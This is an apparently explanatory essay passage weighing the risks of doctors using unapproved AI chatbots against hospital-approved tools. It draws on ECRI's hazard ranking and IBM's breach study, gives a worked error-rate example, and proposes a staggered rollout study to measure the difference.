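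Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI picks the hazards it considers most urgent, which are not necessarily the most frequent or severe. The top hazard covers chatbot use by clinicians and by patients at home. Two hazards of the formal channel are also on the list. Underuse of medication safety technology around surgery ranks sixth, and technology that hospitals introduce in ways that lead to unsafe work ranks ninth.

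IBM, which sells security software, studies the cost of data breaches every year. In its 2025 study, one in five of the 600 organisations had suffered a breach involving unapproved AI. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of unapproved AI use than at those with little or none. But all 600 had suffered some kind of breach, so the one-in-five figure doesn't apply to employers in general. Organisations that fail to notice unapproved AI may also have weak security generally, which would make their breaches more expensive anyway. The study covers many industries and measures financial cost, so it can't show how often an unapproved chatbot's advice harms a patient.

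### When the phone has the better model

Some doctors go outside the formal channel because they think the tools there are better, and they may be right. A hospital that takes a year to test and buy a chatbot can end up with an outdated model, while a doctor with a private subscription gets new models when they come out.

Suppose the approved tool gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000 and the private one gives 20, and that doctors catch 40% of the errors in each. That leaves 30 errors with the approved tool and 12 with the private one. The hospital's other checks would have to catch 18 of those 30, or 60%, to bring the approved tool down to 12 as well. That is a high rate to expect, given how the reviews at the two law firms went.

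This assumes that both tools have the same information. An approved tool can connect to the patient's record, as NHS England wants scribes to do, but a doctor using her phone has to type in the details, and may leave some out to protect the patient's privacy. A stronger model could then give worse advice than the hospital's weaker one, particularly if she also omits a drug or a kidney problem because it doesn't seem relevant.

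OpenEvidence is the strongest counterexample to the view that AI use outside the formal channel is dangerous. According to the Betsy Lehman Center, it answers clinical questions from medical sources such as the New England Journal of Medicine, and only physicians can use it. Doctors can sign up without going through their hospital, and the company said in 2025 that more than 40% of US physicians used it daily. ECRI deliberately left such specialised services out of its tests, so its ranking of chatbots as the top hazard isn't evidence against them.

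A doctor who asks OpenEvidence about a drug dose in kidney failure, without identifying the patient, loses little protection by working outside the formal channel. She can check the sources herself, although the dermatology physicians who tested CORA were least likely to keep a correct answer when they thought a source supported CORA's error. If her hospital bought a licence for the same service, the answers would be no more accurate.

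An approved tool would let the hospital notice a pattern of errors. If an approved AI scribe leaves a drug out of one note in 200, a pharmacist who sees several such notes can report it, and the supplier can fix the fault for everyone. If 100 doctors each use a private scribe with the same fault, the hospital may treat each omission as the individual doctor's mistake. But a fault in an approved tool can affect every department at once, as when wrong scores reached all of Allegheny County's screeners. Private users spread across several products are unlikely to share the same fault.

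### What a direct test would need

Charlotin's database, ECRI's ranking and IBM's study don't include the most important comparison, between the error rates or patient outcomes of professionals doing the same work with approved and unapproved tools. This comparison is hard to make because people who break a rule seldom report their mistakes, and an ethics board is unlikely to approve a study that assigns doctors to use unapproved tools.

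A hospital introducing its first approved chatbot could roughly estimate how much more dangerous unapproved use is. It could bring the tool in one department at a time, in random order, and promise not to punish anyone for what they had used before. Reviewers who did not know which tool a doctor had used could then check a sample of letters from every department for invented or missing details. Comparing departments would show the effect of supplying the tool. Comparing letters drafted on private accounts with those drafted in the approved chatbot would give a rough figure for the extra harm each time a doctor uses a private account instead, though keener or more careful doctors might favour one of the two. Privacy breaches would need a separate count, since a doctor can paste a patient's whole record into a public chatbot and still produce a letter free of errors.
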